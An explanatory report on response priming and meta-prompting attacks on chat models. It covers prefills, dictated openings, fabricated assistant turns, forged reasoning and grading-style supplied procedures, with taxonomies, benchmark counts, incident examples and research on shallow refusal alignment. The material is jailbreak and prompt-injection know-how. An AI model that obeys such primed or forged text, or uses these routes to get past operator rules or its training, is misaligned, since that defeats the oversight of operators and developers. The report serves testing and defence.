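# Response priming and meta-prompting: attacks that supply the start of a model's answer, its reasoning or its grading procedure

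## What the two kinds of attack are

Response priming and meta-prompting are techniques for getting a language model to produce text that its developer trained it to withhold or that the organisation running it told it to withhold. In response priming, the attacker tells the model how to begin its answer or writes the beginning for it. In meta-prompting, the attacker gives the model a procedure for reasoning or judging that produces the withheld text when the model follows it. Both techniques rely on ordinary features of chat models and leave the model itself unchanged, and developers use harmless versions of both every day.

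### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes a token as an atomic unit of text such as a word or a piece of a word. The model produces one token at a time. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the next token as

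P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far. Nothing in the expression records who wrote those earlier tokens. If a person types the first ten, the model computes the eleventh just as it would have done after generating the same ten itself.

For chat products, developers train the model on text formatted as a conversation, in which each message has a role. System messages hold the standing instructions of whoever runs the service, user messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. OpenAI also separates its own system messages from those of the outside developer, and gives the output of software tools its own role. Before each run, software joins the messages into a single sequence, with markers between turns.

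The model usually keeps no record of the conversation between runs. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the interface programs use to call its Claude models, describes the exchange as stateless, meaning that the caller sends all the earlier turns with every request and the model generates the next one. An optional setting now lets Anthropic's server hold the conversation, but otherwise the history is whatever the caller sends.

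Roles also determine whose instructions take priority. OpenAI ranks system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, and gives assistant messages no authority. Training tries to teach the model to follow this ranking, but the model always computes each token's probability from the tokens before it. Text that an attacker writes into the assistant's turn therefore still shifts those probabilities, even though it has no authority.

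A model that has only learned to continue text will also continue harmful text. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests. Meta's *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for acceptable answers; and direct preference optimization, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. According to Struppek and colleagues, such training often works by making refusal words highly probable immediately after a harmful request. Researchers call alignment shallow when this effect is concentrated in the first few words of the answer.

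Many recent models also have a reasoning stage, in which the model writes out its thinking before its final answer. OpenAI hides this text from users and developers, except perhaps in summary, partly because it may contain content that would break the rules in an answer. The final answer depends on the reasoning tokens in the same way as on any other tokens before it, so an attacker who can write in the reasoning has a second place to intervene. Here, "forged reasoning" means attacker-written text made to look like the model's own thinking.

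### Response priming

Researchers use "priming" for different attacks. Pavlova and colleagues use "response priming" for a user message that prescribes the phrasing of the reply, and list it alongside refusal suppression, which tells the model to avoid its stock phrases for declining. Struppek and colleagues note that "priming attack" is another name for a prefill, which is text placed directly in the model's turn. *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "contextual priming" from cognitive psychology for an attack in which an invented earlier answer influences the next one. Response priming here covers all three, because in each the attacker tries to determine how the answer starts or what it appears to follow from.

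The technique has legitimate uses. Anthropic recommended prefills in an older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, for skipping preambles, keeping a role-played character consistent and forcing a data format such as JSON. Its current reference page illustrates the feature with a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun. The caller supplies the start of a sentence up to an open bracket, so the model has to add little more than a letter. Whether an opening is an attack depends on the continuation it is meant to obtain, so a tester who flags every supplied opening will mostly flag ordinary software.

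### Three meanings of meta-prompting

"Meta-prompting" causes more confusion, because its established meanings have little in common.

In prompt engineering, meta-prompting is a scaffold for difficult tasks and involves no attacker. Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, have one model act as a conductor, which splits a problem into parts and writes instructions for "experts". These are fresh runs of the same model that see only what the conductor passes to them. The conductor then checks their work and assembles an answer. GPT-4 with this scaffold and a Python interpreter beat the same model with a plain prompt by an average of 17.1% across a set of puzzles and programming tasks.

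Red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, use "meta-prompting" differently, to mean asking the model itself to suggest attacks or parts of attacks. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) recorded the strategy under that name, based on interviews with 28 practitioners in the winter of 2022–23. One participant would show the model how its output differed from what they wanted, and ask what request would have produced the output they wanted. *Jailbreaking Taxonomy* (McNeil, 2025), a guide from the data company Innodata, defines the word in the same way.

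The remaining use of "meta-prompting" is for an attack on the way a model processes a request. 0DIN's *Meta Prompting*, an entry in the attack catalogue of a bug-bounty programme for AI models, describes it as manipulating "the prompting process itself". The entry is loosely defined. It keeps two technique names that Inie and colleagues had listed under their own meaning of the term, and adds "deceptive formatting", in which user text imitates system instructions or the model's own output.

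From here on, this report uses "meta-prompting" in a narrower version of this last sense, where the attacker supplies a procedure for reasoning or judging and following it produces the forbidden content. Attacks that imitate the model's output count as response priming. The narrower definition is useful because a supplied procedure need not contain any of the answer, which leaves nothing for a filter that looks for suspicious openings to detect.

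### Four routes and the access each one needs

Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant whose system message tells it to recommend books and never to reveal how a novel ends. A visitor asks how a mystery about a lighthouse keeper ends, and the assistant declines. An attack can only extract information the model has, and here the model has the plot, from its training or from the library's catalogue. An attacker can get around the refusal in four ways, which differ most in what the attacker must control.

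| Route | What the attacker supplies | Access needed | Who writes the first word of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | The first words of the model's current turn | Control of the model's turn | The attacker |
| Requested opening | An instruction about the first words | An ordinary user message | The model |
| Fabricated turn | A finished earlier answer | Control of the history, or counterfeit role markers that pass through user text | The model |
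| Supplied procedure | Steps for reasoning or grading | An ordinary user message | The model |

With a prefill, the attacker writes the start of the assistant's reply, such as "In the last chapter, the keeper", so the model cannot open with a refusal. In the notation of Struppek and colleagues, the attacker fixes the first k tokens and the model starts at token k + 1, which it draws from a distribution that depends on both the request and the planted tokens. The model can still break off and decline mid-sentence, but the planted tokens make this less likely.

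Anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply the start of its answer, because they control every token the model reads. With a hosted model, it depends on the provider. Anthropic lets some of its models continue a partly written assistant message (a prefill) and returns an error for the rest. A visitor typing into the library's web page can write in the assistant's turn only if the library's software allows it.

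A user can request an opening with only the text box. The visitor asks for the ending and adds that the reply must start with the words "In the last chapter". People often confuse this with a prefill, but here the words are an instruction in the user's turn. The model still generates its own first token, so it can refuse at the point where refusal training is strongest. Under OpenAI's ranking, the library's rule also outranks the visitor's demand. For both reasons the attack is weaker than a prefill, but every user of every chat product can try it.

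For a fabricated turn, the attacker adds messages to the conversation history that the assistant never wrote. In the mystery example, the history shows the assistant summarising the first two-thirds of the book and offering to go on, and the visitor's latest message accepts the offer. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) describes this pattern for harmful requests, with an invented reply on the sensitive subject, a statement of willingness and a yes-or-no question to which the attacker answers yes. It traces the weakness to the stateless handling of history. OpenAI states that developers may send assistant messages that the assistant did not generate, and there are good reasons to allow this, such as showing a model examples of the style a developer wants.

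The invented answer need not be detailed. Miao and colleagues test one version where the answer is complete and the attacker asks for an alternative, and another where it is only an outline for the model to fill in. In the library example, the outline might be a list of chapter headings with the last entry blank.

An attacker whose program calls the model directly can set earlier assistant messages to any text. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes how someone with only a text box can try to counterfeit those messages by typing the markers that separate turns. Success depends on whether the application strips or neutralises the markers. The paper also uses a planted history to imitate a prefill when the attacker cannot write in the model's current turn, so a provider that blocks prefilling may not have blocked planted histories.

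In an attack that supplies a procedure, the visitor gives the assistant a grading task instead of asking how the novel ends. The message presents three candidate endings for a reading group's quiz and asks the assistant to mark each from 1 to 5 for accuracy against the book, with a reason for every mark. A model that follows the steps faithfully reveals the ending in both the marks and the reasons. Each step resembles routine work for a library assistant, and the reply is what discloses the ending, so a check on the wording of the request can miss the attack where a check on the reply would catch it.

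### What counts as success

Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which it obtains the forbidden content. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most researchers use a judge model, a second language model that reads each request and reply and grades the reply. Miao and colleagues have their judge score each reply from 1 to 5 and count only a 5 as a success.

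An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the number of attempts behind it. Pavlova and colleagues write ASR@k for the share of requests on which at least one of k conversations succeeds. If an attack works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, its ASR is 2% with one attempt, about 18% with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and about 90% with 115. Struppek and colleagues try 115 prefills, made up of 23 kinds in five variants each, and one of their two measures counts the attack on a request as successful if any of the 115 works.

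A judge also needs a copy of the secret to check whether an attack has extracted it. If a prefill pushes the library's assistant to invent an ending in which the keeper sails away, a judge without the true ending will record a success even though the assistant did not reveal the real one. The test then measures the assistant's willingness to answer rather than whether it disclosed the secret.

### Jailbreak or prompt injection

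Response priming and meta-prompting are described both as jailbreaks and as prompt injections, terms that people often treat as synonyms. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) distinguish the two in *SoK*, a survey of attack construction. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content the model learned to refuse. A prompt injection overrides the trusted instructions of an application or a user, which works because the model fails to separate those instructions from untrusted text. The categories overlap, but neither contains the other.

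By that test, the library's visitor is committing a prompt injection, because the rule against revealing a mystery's ending exists only in the library's system message. Developers don't train models to treat such endings as dangerous. The injection is direct when the visitor types it, but it would be indirect if someone hid a dictated opening for the answer in a book review that the assistant later retrieved from the catalogue. If the visitor sought instructions for a weapon instead of the ending, and there were no system message, the same four routes would be jailbreaks.

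An attacker's access tends to determine which of the two kinds of attack they attempt. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home also writes the system message, so they have no operator's rules to override and the only obstacle is the model's training. Prefill attacks on such models are therefore nearly always jailbreaks. Someone who can only type into the text box of another person's product may face both the operator's rules and the model's training, and a single message can be an attempt to override both.

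## How to name and classify an attack

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" identify the rules that an attacker wants to get past, but not how the attacker built the message. A tester needs to know how the message was built to find the same attack in a benchmark or compare results from two papers. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of dataset labels and found 1,488 categories. Of these, 709 described something other than the message's construction, such as the attacker's goal, the channel that carried the text or the method that generated it.

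### A list from practitioners

Inie and colleagues compiled one of the early lists from 1,603 minutes of interviews with people who attacked models for fun or for a living. They tagged the transcripts and sorted what they found into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, counting "stop sequences" twice because it appears under two strategies. The strategies fall into five categories: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems. The researchers named the strategies themselves but took most of the technique names from the participants' own words.

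Meta-prompting is one of two strategies under "stratagems", a category for ruses that often depend on knowing something about how models work. The other is "scattershot", which means regenerating a reply, starting a new conversation or changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. The pairing makes sense because the interviewees used "meta-prompting" to mean getting the model to help with the attack. Both strategies are mostly ways of searching for a prompt that works, rather than types of prompt.

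Response priming has no entry in the list. The closest entry is "servile language", which one participant illustrated with the word "gladly". Damianakis and Psounis could not tell whether the participant wanted the reply to open with that word or was using it as an emotional appeal. The missing entry is only weak evidence that practitioners weren't using response priming, because the list covers only what the 28 interviewees happened to mention. Inie and colleagues observed that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies.

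### GOAT and its seven attacks

By October 2024, response priming was a named attack in an automated tool. Pavlova and colleagues built the tool, GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), at Meta to imitate a person who tries one trick after another in the same conversation. They gave it seven attacks in three groups.

- **Output starters and contents:** response priming and refusal suppression.
- **Safe response distractors:** topic splitting, which hides the request in a stack of harmless ones; dual response, which asks for a safe and an unsafe answer together; and opposite intent, which obtains a safe answer and then asks the model to reverse it.
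- **Fictional scenarios:** hypotheticals, and personas for the model to play.

The attacker in GOAT is a language model that its developers trained to be helpful regardless of safety. Its instructions contain a definition and sample conversations for each attack. Before each message, it writes an observation about the target model's last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal and a strategy for the next turn. The target model receives only the message.

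Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with up to five turns per conversation. Llama 3.0 70B graded the replies. With ten conversations per request, GOAT's attack success rate (ASR@10) was 97% against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo.

Those numbers are high in large part because the attacker had ten attempts at each request. If the conversations were independent and the requests equally difficult, a success rate of about 30% per conversation would be enough to reach 97% over ten attempts, and about 19% would be enough to reach 88%. The figures also don't measure response priming on its own, because the attacker model could use and combine any of the seven attacks. They measure how well the full set of attacks worked on two models from 2024, one of them the small 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and they are a poor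 guide to how vulnerable a current model is.

### PIAtlas and its six classes

GOAT sorts its seven attacks into three intuitive groups but gives no rule for placing a new one. In PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, the labeller classifies an attack by holding the attacker's request fixed and checking which other part of the text has changed.

The rule is based on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. In this account, the model makes six decisions: what the text says, who it comes from, which instructions it contains and where they rank, whether there is good reason to comply, what situation the model is in, and what form its answer should take. Each decision depends on one part of the text, which an attacker can change without changing the request. The table applies the six resulting classes to the library assistant that must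 not reveal how a novel ends.

| Class | Part of the text that changes | A library visitor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Declares the rule about endings cancelled |
| Structural spoofing | Its apparent source | Formats the request to look like a system message |
| Obfuscation | Its legibility to inspection | Writes the request in a cipher |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claims to be the head librarian |
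| Scenario framing | The situation | Casts the assistant as a critic who discusses every ending |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Requires the reply to start with "In the last chapter" |

The classes divide into 34 techniques, which divide into 131 recognisable forms. Output coercion has three techniques: response priming, refusal suppression and forced format. GOAT also puts the first two together.

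In PIAtlas, response priming means constraining either the opening of the reply or the model's reasoning. The simplest form is a required opening. In a seeded continuation, the attacker tells the model to continue from given words. In a pattern continuation, the attacker sets up a pattern whose last slot the reply must fill. In thought seeding, the attacker tells the model what its reasoning must contain or conclude. In a staged denial, the attacker requires the reply to open with a refusal or a protest before it complies. An automatic check that looks for refusal wording in the first sentence would count a successful staged denial as a failed attack.

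A label applies to a span, the shortest stretch of text that changes one part, so a message with several spans can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis compare this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table and a molecule can combine several elements.

Damianakis and Psounis do not claim that their six classes are final. None of the 1,488 categories from other schemes needed a seventh class, which is some support for the six. But they did the mapping themselves and gave many categories alternative placements joined by "or", so the exercise is closer to a consistency check than to an independent test.

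### Dictating a reply and faking one

The most important boundary rule for response priming separates output coercion, which dictates what the assistant says next, from structural spoofing, which fakes what it has already said. A library visitor who demands that the reply begin "In the last chapter" is using output coercion. If the visitor instead types a fake earlier reply in which the assistant has already started on the plot, the attack is structural spoofing.

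Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks on reasoning the same way. Forged reasoning is structural spoofing because it imitates the model's own output. Telling the model what its thinking should say is output coercion, and the technique is thought seeding. Telling it not to think at all is also output coercion, but the technique is refusal suppression. An attacker who only argues the case in their own voice is using social engineering. If they also tell the model to reason along the lines of that argument, the attack is both social engineering and output coercion.

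PIAtlas classifies a counterfeit reply that breaks off mid-sentence as structural spoofing. Such a reply prompts the model to finish it, much as a seeded continuation does, but a seeded continuation needs an explicit instruction to continue the given words. If the visitor only claims, in ordinary prose, that the assistant agreed yesterday to reveal the ending, the attack is social engineering because it has no counterfeit structure.

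These distinctions matter because no single defence works on every attack. Damianakis and Psounis pair structural spoofing with methods that separate trusted from untrusted text, and output coercion with limits on prefilling, output checks and format validation. Stripping fake role markers from user messages, for example, does not stop an attacker from dictating how the model's answer begins.

A genuine prefill fits neither class cleanly. PIAtlas assumes that the attacker writes in the user's message or in material that the application reads, whereas a prefill goes into the model's own turn. Damianakis and Psounis gave a prefill attack from another taxonomy two "closest matches", a seeded continuation and a forged assistant turn. PIAtlas also covers only prompt injection, so a prefill on an open-weight model with no system message is outside its scope. Its labels can still describe what the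 text does.

Meta-prompting, in the sense of a supplied procedure, has no single class in PIAtlas either. An instruction that dictates the conclusion of the model's reasoning is output coercion. Instruction manipulation includes both "proxy requests", which are tasks that yield the withheld text once the model completes them, and standing rules for how the model should process later text. Bad Likert Judge, a published attack that gives the model a grader's role, is classed as scenario framing for the role and as instruction manipulation for the sample answers it requests. A tester who records only PIAtlas classes will therefore file supplied procedures under several classes, so it helps to add "meta-prompting" as an extra tag.

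### How often the classes appear in test data

Damianakis and Psounis also counted the classes in public data. They merged twenty prompt-injection datasets into PICorpus, a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, and labelled 8,663 of its records. Of these, 4,663 are curated templates from 13 benchmarks, with the specific request taken out where possible. The other 4,000 come from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and adapted to its defences.

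Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and quoted the words it based each one on. As a check, one of the two researchers labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. For output coercion, 90% of the model's labels agreed with the researcher's, and the model found 92% of the cases the researcher had marked. Because only one person labelled these records, the check does not measure whether two people would agree on the labels.

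Output coercion appears in 391 of the curated templates, or 8.4%. Correcting for labelling errors lowers the estimate to 7.9%, with a 95% interval from 6.1% to 9.5%. Instruction manipulation appears in 99.2% and structural spoofing in 35.3%.

Only 3 of the 391 templates are labelled as output coercion alone, but the labelling rules make this unsurprising. The attacker's request normally counts as a plain command, which is a form of instruction manipulation, so nearly any complete attack with a dictated opening gets at least two labels. The 75 templates that combine output coercion with a persona are better evidence that attackers mix output coercion with other tricks.

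Six of the 13 benchmarks contain no output coercion: ASB, TaskTracker, SEP, AgentDojo, Open-Prompt-Injection and AgentDyn. In InjecAgent, about 1% of the 105 templates contain it. Most of the templates that contain it, about 280 of 391, are in PIArena, where they make up 57% of the 495 templates.

PIArena's coverage may not help with response priming either. The example that Damianakis and Psounis reproduce from it is forced format, because it orders the model to answer with only two fixed sentences. Since the 391 templates also include forced format and refusal suppression, the share that dictates an opening or a line of reasoning must be smaller than 8.4%, possibly much smaller.

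These gaps limit what a good benchmark score shows. Developers often evaluate defences for agents, models that act through software tools, on AgentDojo. It contains no attacks that dictate the opening of the model's answer, so a defence can stop every attack in it without being tested on one. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish the share of its attacks in each class and include several distinct templates per class, with extra weight on obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion. This would help, but class shares are too coarse to show whether a benchmark covers response priming, because its output-coercion attacks could all be demands about format. Counts for each technique would show this if they were more reliable, but in the 300-record check, the model and the researcher chose identical sets of techniques for only 56% of records.

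Damianakis and Psounis also want benchmarks to include attacks from people who can see a defence and respond to it. One apparent reason is that structural spoofing more than doubles in their competition sample, from 35% to 76%. Output coercion rises only from 8.4% to 11.8%, and the corrected intervals overlap. Structural spoofing includes fake tags and tool results as well as invented replies, so the 76% doesn't measure fabricated turns alone. It also counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, and only 1.4% of the distinct submissions to the competition achieved their goal.

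The security incidents that Damianakis and Psounis reviewed include examples of both response priming and structural spoofing. In RoguePilot, which Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, a hidden comment in a GitHub issue gave the Copilot coding assistant a series of steps. The comment also used response priming by scripting what Copilot should tell the user before each step. In the same month, HiddenLayer demonstrated structural spoofing against OpenClaw, an AI agent, by showing that a web page could imitate its control sequences to forge both a user's message and the agent's own reasoning. Across 13 incidents from 2024 to 2026, five involved structural spoofing and two involved output coercion.

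### The same attacks under other names

Testers will meet the vocabulary of four other schemes in bug reports and papers. The 0DIN bug-bounty programme has its own catalogue. HiddenLayer's Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) scheme groups techniques into eight tactics. Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) sort jailbreaks into seven families by the mechanism that gets past a model's safeguards, and version 0.7 of the MLCommons taxonomy (February 2026) sorts single-turn jailbreaks into four. For the last three schemes, the table follows the category lists that Damianakis and Psounis transcribed.

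| Scheme | Response priming | Meta-prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 0DIN | Imitated model output is "deceptive formatting", inside the Meta Prompting entry | An entry of its own |
| APE | A technique called "response priming", with separate ones for spoofed conversations and spoofed chains of thought | A technique called "meta prompting" |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | "Prefix injection", among the goal-conflicting attacks | No entry of that name |
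| MLCommons 0.7 | No category; one prefill attack appears under "length / prefix-suffix wrappers" | No entry of that name |

APE is closest to PIAtlas because it also separates a primed response from a spoofed conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues put a dictated opening and a fake history under the same heading, "prefix injection", so a success rate for it could describe either output coercion or structural spoofing, and a reader has to check the attack text to find out which. MLCommons places prefills among wrappers, next to prompts padded with harmless text, where someone searching its categories for prefills might not think to look.

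Sources use the term "meta-prompting" for different things. Damianakis and Psounis classify APE's version as instruction manipulation, along with overriding earlier instructions and adding emphasis. Arcanum, a security firm, uses the term in its taxonomy to mean asking the model to write the attack, as the 2022–23 interviewees did.

Names for a dictated opening vary just as much. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "prefix injection" in its taxonomy, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue calls it "affirmation", and the academic *Attack Atlas* calls it "leading response". The most misleading name is "dialogue injection", which refers to phrases that the reply must include in MHJ, a 2024 dataset of human jailbreaks, but to counterfeit turns in *Dialogue Injection Attack*. Test reports are much easier to compare when they quote or describe the relevant span instead of giving only a name.

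### Labelling an attack step by step

Damianakis and Psounis apply their tests in a fixed order, decoding disguised text first and leaving the catch-all class for last. The procedure below keeps their order and adds a step at the start and another at the end for distinctions that PIAtlas leaves out.

1. Write down what the attacker wants and which parts of the conversation they control. If they can write in the model's current turn, record a prefill.
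2. Decode or translate any disguised text and label the disguise as obfuscation. Use the decoded version from then on.
3. Look for text that imitates part of the conversation, such as a role label, an earlier reply, a piece of reasoning or a tool result. Label it structural spoofing.
4. Look for hard constraints on the reply, including bans on refusing. Label them output coercion. A general request to be careful or thorough does not count.
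5. Label any role or situation given to the model as scenario framing, and any claim offered as a reason to comply as social engineering.
6. Label the instruction itself as instruction manipulation, noting whether it is a plain command, an override or a proxy request.
7. Add the everyday name (requested opening, fabricated turn, forged reasoning or supplied procedure) and copy out the words that justify each label.

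For example, a visitor asks how the lighthouse mystery ends and insists that the reply start with "In the last chapter". The question is a plain command, so it is labelled instruction manipulation, as almost every attack is. The demand about the opening is labelled output coercion, with response priming as the technique and "requested opening" as the everyday name.

Now suppose the visitor also types a fake earlier turn in which the assistant summarises most of the book and offers to finish. Leaving aside the plain command, the fake turn is structural spoofing and the demand about the next reply is output coercion. The record should include both labels, because a filter that removes the fake turn will leave the demand in place. The tester should then rerun the message with each part alone to see which part the attack depends on.

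The grading version takes more judgement to classify. The instruction to mark three candidate endings, with reasons, is a proxy request. Saying that the marks are for a reading group's quiz adds a reason to comply, which is social engineering. Also telling the assistant to act as an examiner is scenario framing, and ordering it to return only marks and reasons is forced format, which falls under output coercion. The everyday name for all of these variants is a supplied procedure, although their PIAtlas labels differ.

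Finally, a programmer with direct access to the model might place "In the last chapter" at the start of the assistant's current turn. The record should list "prefill" first and the forged assistant turn only as the nearest PIAtlas label. Merging this case with the one where the opening is requested would combine results from attackers with very different access.

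## Why a supplied opening changes the rest of the answer

Refusal training has its greatest effect on the first few tokens of an answer, so prefilling those tokens is a stronger attack than asking the model to begin with the same words.

### Starting past the refusal

In the notation used earlier, the model normally draws its first token from P(y₁ | x), where x is the request and everything that precedes it. After a supplied opening of k tokens, the first token that the model chooses for itself comes from

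P(yₖ₊₁ | x, opening)

The model never samples the first token from P(y₁ | x), so it skips the position where a refusal was most likely. Struppek and colleagues add that a compliant opening also makes refusal words less likely at the next position, because the text so far implies that the model will comply.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe an extreme case. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

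P(answer | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token)

Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two, which is 0, so the model passes every test that only sends it harmful requests. An attacker who supplies the first token always gets the rest.

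With a requested opening, the attacker needs two things to happen. The library's visitor must get the assistant to write "In the last chapter" and then to carry on and reveal the ending. If the assistant obeys the demand 20% of the time and carries on 60% of the time after that, the request works 12% of the time. A prefill with the same words would work 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the visitor's demand has no further effect once the opening is in place.)

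### Measuring shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues tested how close real models come to the extreme case by comparing two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models, the versions from before chat and safety training. They took 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. They gave each chat model and its base model the same request and the same first part of the harmful answer, then compared the two models' probabilities for the next token.

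Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(aligned ‖ base) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v) · log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows when the aligned model gives high probability to tokens the base model rates as unlikely. Averaging over the 330 answers gives one number for each position. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later.

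Qi and colleagues ran two further experiments that connect this measurement to behaviour. In the first, they wrote the start of a refusal into the base models' turn. This reduced the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, depending on the wording, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A base model can therefore already finish a refusal once given its opening, so safety training can achieve most of its visible effect just by making that opening likely. The chat models' refusals are in fact formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests.

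The second experiment prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of the harmful answers. The attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as expected if alignment is shallow. But the model still avoided giving a harmful answer in 43% of cases after 40 tokens of harmful text, so its alignment had some effect later in the answer too.

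A low divergence late in an answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. Later words in a fixed text are usually easier to predict, so two models tend to agree on them whatever their training. Important changes can also have little effect on the measure. If safety training raised the probability of turning back at some token from 0.01% to 2%, the divergence there would rise by less than 0.1. The late value of 0.5 in Llama 3.1 is large enough to include several such changes, which is consistent with later evidence that a safety signal persists deep into an answer.

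Alignment need not be shallow. In October, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described the alignment of current models as shallow, but it cited the 2024 work for this claim. In November, *SAVeR²* (2026) applied the same measure to a method that trains models to reason about safety. The divergence from the base model stayed high on safety data, through both the reasoning and the final answer, and stayed low on general data. A tester should therefore measure a new model before assuming that its alignment is shallow. The tester also needs to try the attacks, because a high divergence shows only that training changed the model's predictions.

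### A toy model of turning back

A small calculation shows why later positions matter so much. It is a toy model, meant only as an illustration. Suppose a harmful answer has 30 sentences, and at each one the model turns back with the same probability h, regardless of what it has written so far. The chance that it never turns back is

(1 − h)³⁰

For h = 0.02 this is about 55%, and for h = 0.2 it is about 0.1%. A modest tendency to turn back therefore prevents nearly every complete answer, if it persists throughout.

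A shallowly aligned model has a high h at the first sentence and a low h afterwards. If h is 0.98 at the first sentence and 0.02 at each of the other 29, the model completes a harmful answer about 1.1% of the time (0.02 × 0.98²⁹). If an attacker supplies the first sentence, this rises to about 56% (0.98²⁹).

A model that turns back may already have revealed what the attacker wanted. Even with h = 0.2, it writes five sentences without turning back about a third of the time. Five sentences of a long technical procedure may be of little use, but the library's assistant can reveal what happens to the lighthouse keeper in one. In a real model, h will vary with the request and with what the model has already written.

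### The 2023 priming study

*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) describes an early prefill attack. It compares a bare statement of agreement with a longer opening that also starts on the requested content and breaks off mid-sentence. The researchers expected a model to have more trouble backtracking from the longer opening. A second language model without safety training generated the openings in about one second per request, while methods that search for an effective prompt by optimisation could take one to two hours.

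The tests used 485 harmful requests on two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open chat model. The judge model was Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

| Target model | No attack | Bare agreement | Agreement plus start of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | about 20% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 22.9% | 51.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.2% | 85.0% | 85.8% |

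The study's headline improvement of up to 3.3 times is for Llama 2 7B and compares the longer opening with bare agreement. On Vicuna the longer opening made almost no difference, because bare agreement already worked about 85% of the time. The size of the improvement also depends on who or what judges the replies. When one of the researchers labelled the Llama 2 7B replies by hand, the success rates were 90.9% for the longer opening and 35.3% for bare agreement, an improvement of about 2.6 times. Vega and colleagues suspected that apologies in otherwise harmful replies had too much influence on Llama Guard's ratings. They also noticed that some of the successful replies contained only general or possibly incorrect information.

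These models are now outdated, but prefill attacks still work on recent open-weight models, often succeeding on more than 95% of requests.

### Do gradients explain shallow alignment?

Qi and colleagues think that training lacks examples of answers that begin harmfully and then refuse. People who write model answers have no natural reason to write one like that, and reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one. Experiments support this explanation, because adding the missing examples through recovery training makes prefills much less effective.

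Bach and colleagues look for the cause in the gradients. For each token in a training answer, the training software calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter that token's probability, and then adjusts the parameters accordingly. The size of this signal at position t is

‖∂ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / ∂θ‖

where θ stands for the parameters. Bach and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger at early positions, because early tokens depend on less context and influence every prediction that follows. Safety training would then run out of force before it had changed the later positions.

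As presented, this account mostly restates the pattern. The main text defines the size of the gradient but reports no measurements of it. The evidence consists of KL divergences and counts of "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful requests, the count fell from 45 at the first positions to 35 after position 15. It also fell on ordinary requests, from 30 to 25, so at least part of the decline is unrelated to safety. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

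The counts are hard to interpret in any case, because each model's probabilities add up to one. Whenever two models' probabilities differ, each model must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to a conflict between the base model's tendencies and the new training, and the lower late counts to a lack of training. Because they explain each end of the answer differently, their account could fit almost any curve.

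A more basic objection is that developers train base models with the same kind of token-by-token objective, and those models learn to continue long texts. If gradients always faded with position, that training would fail too. An explanation of shallow alignment therefore has to identify something specific to refusals.

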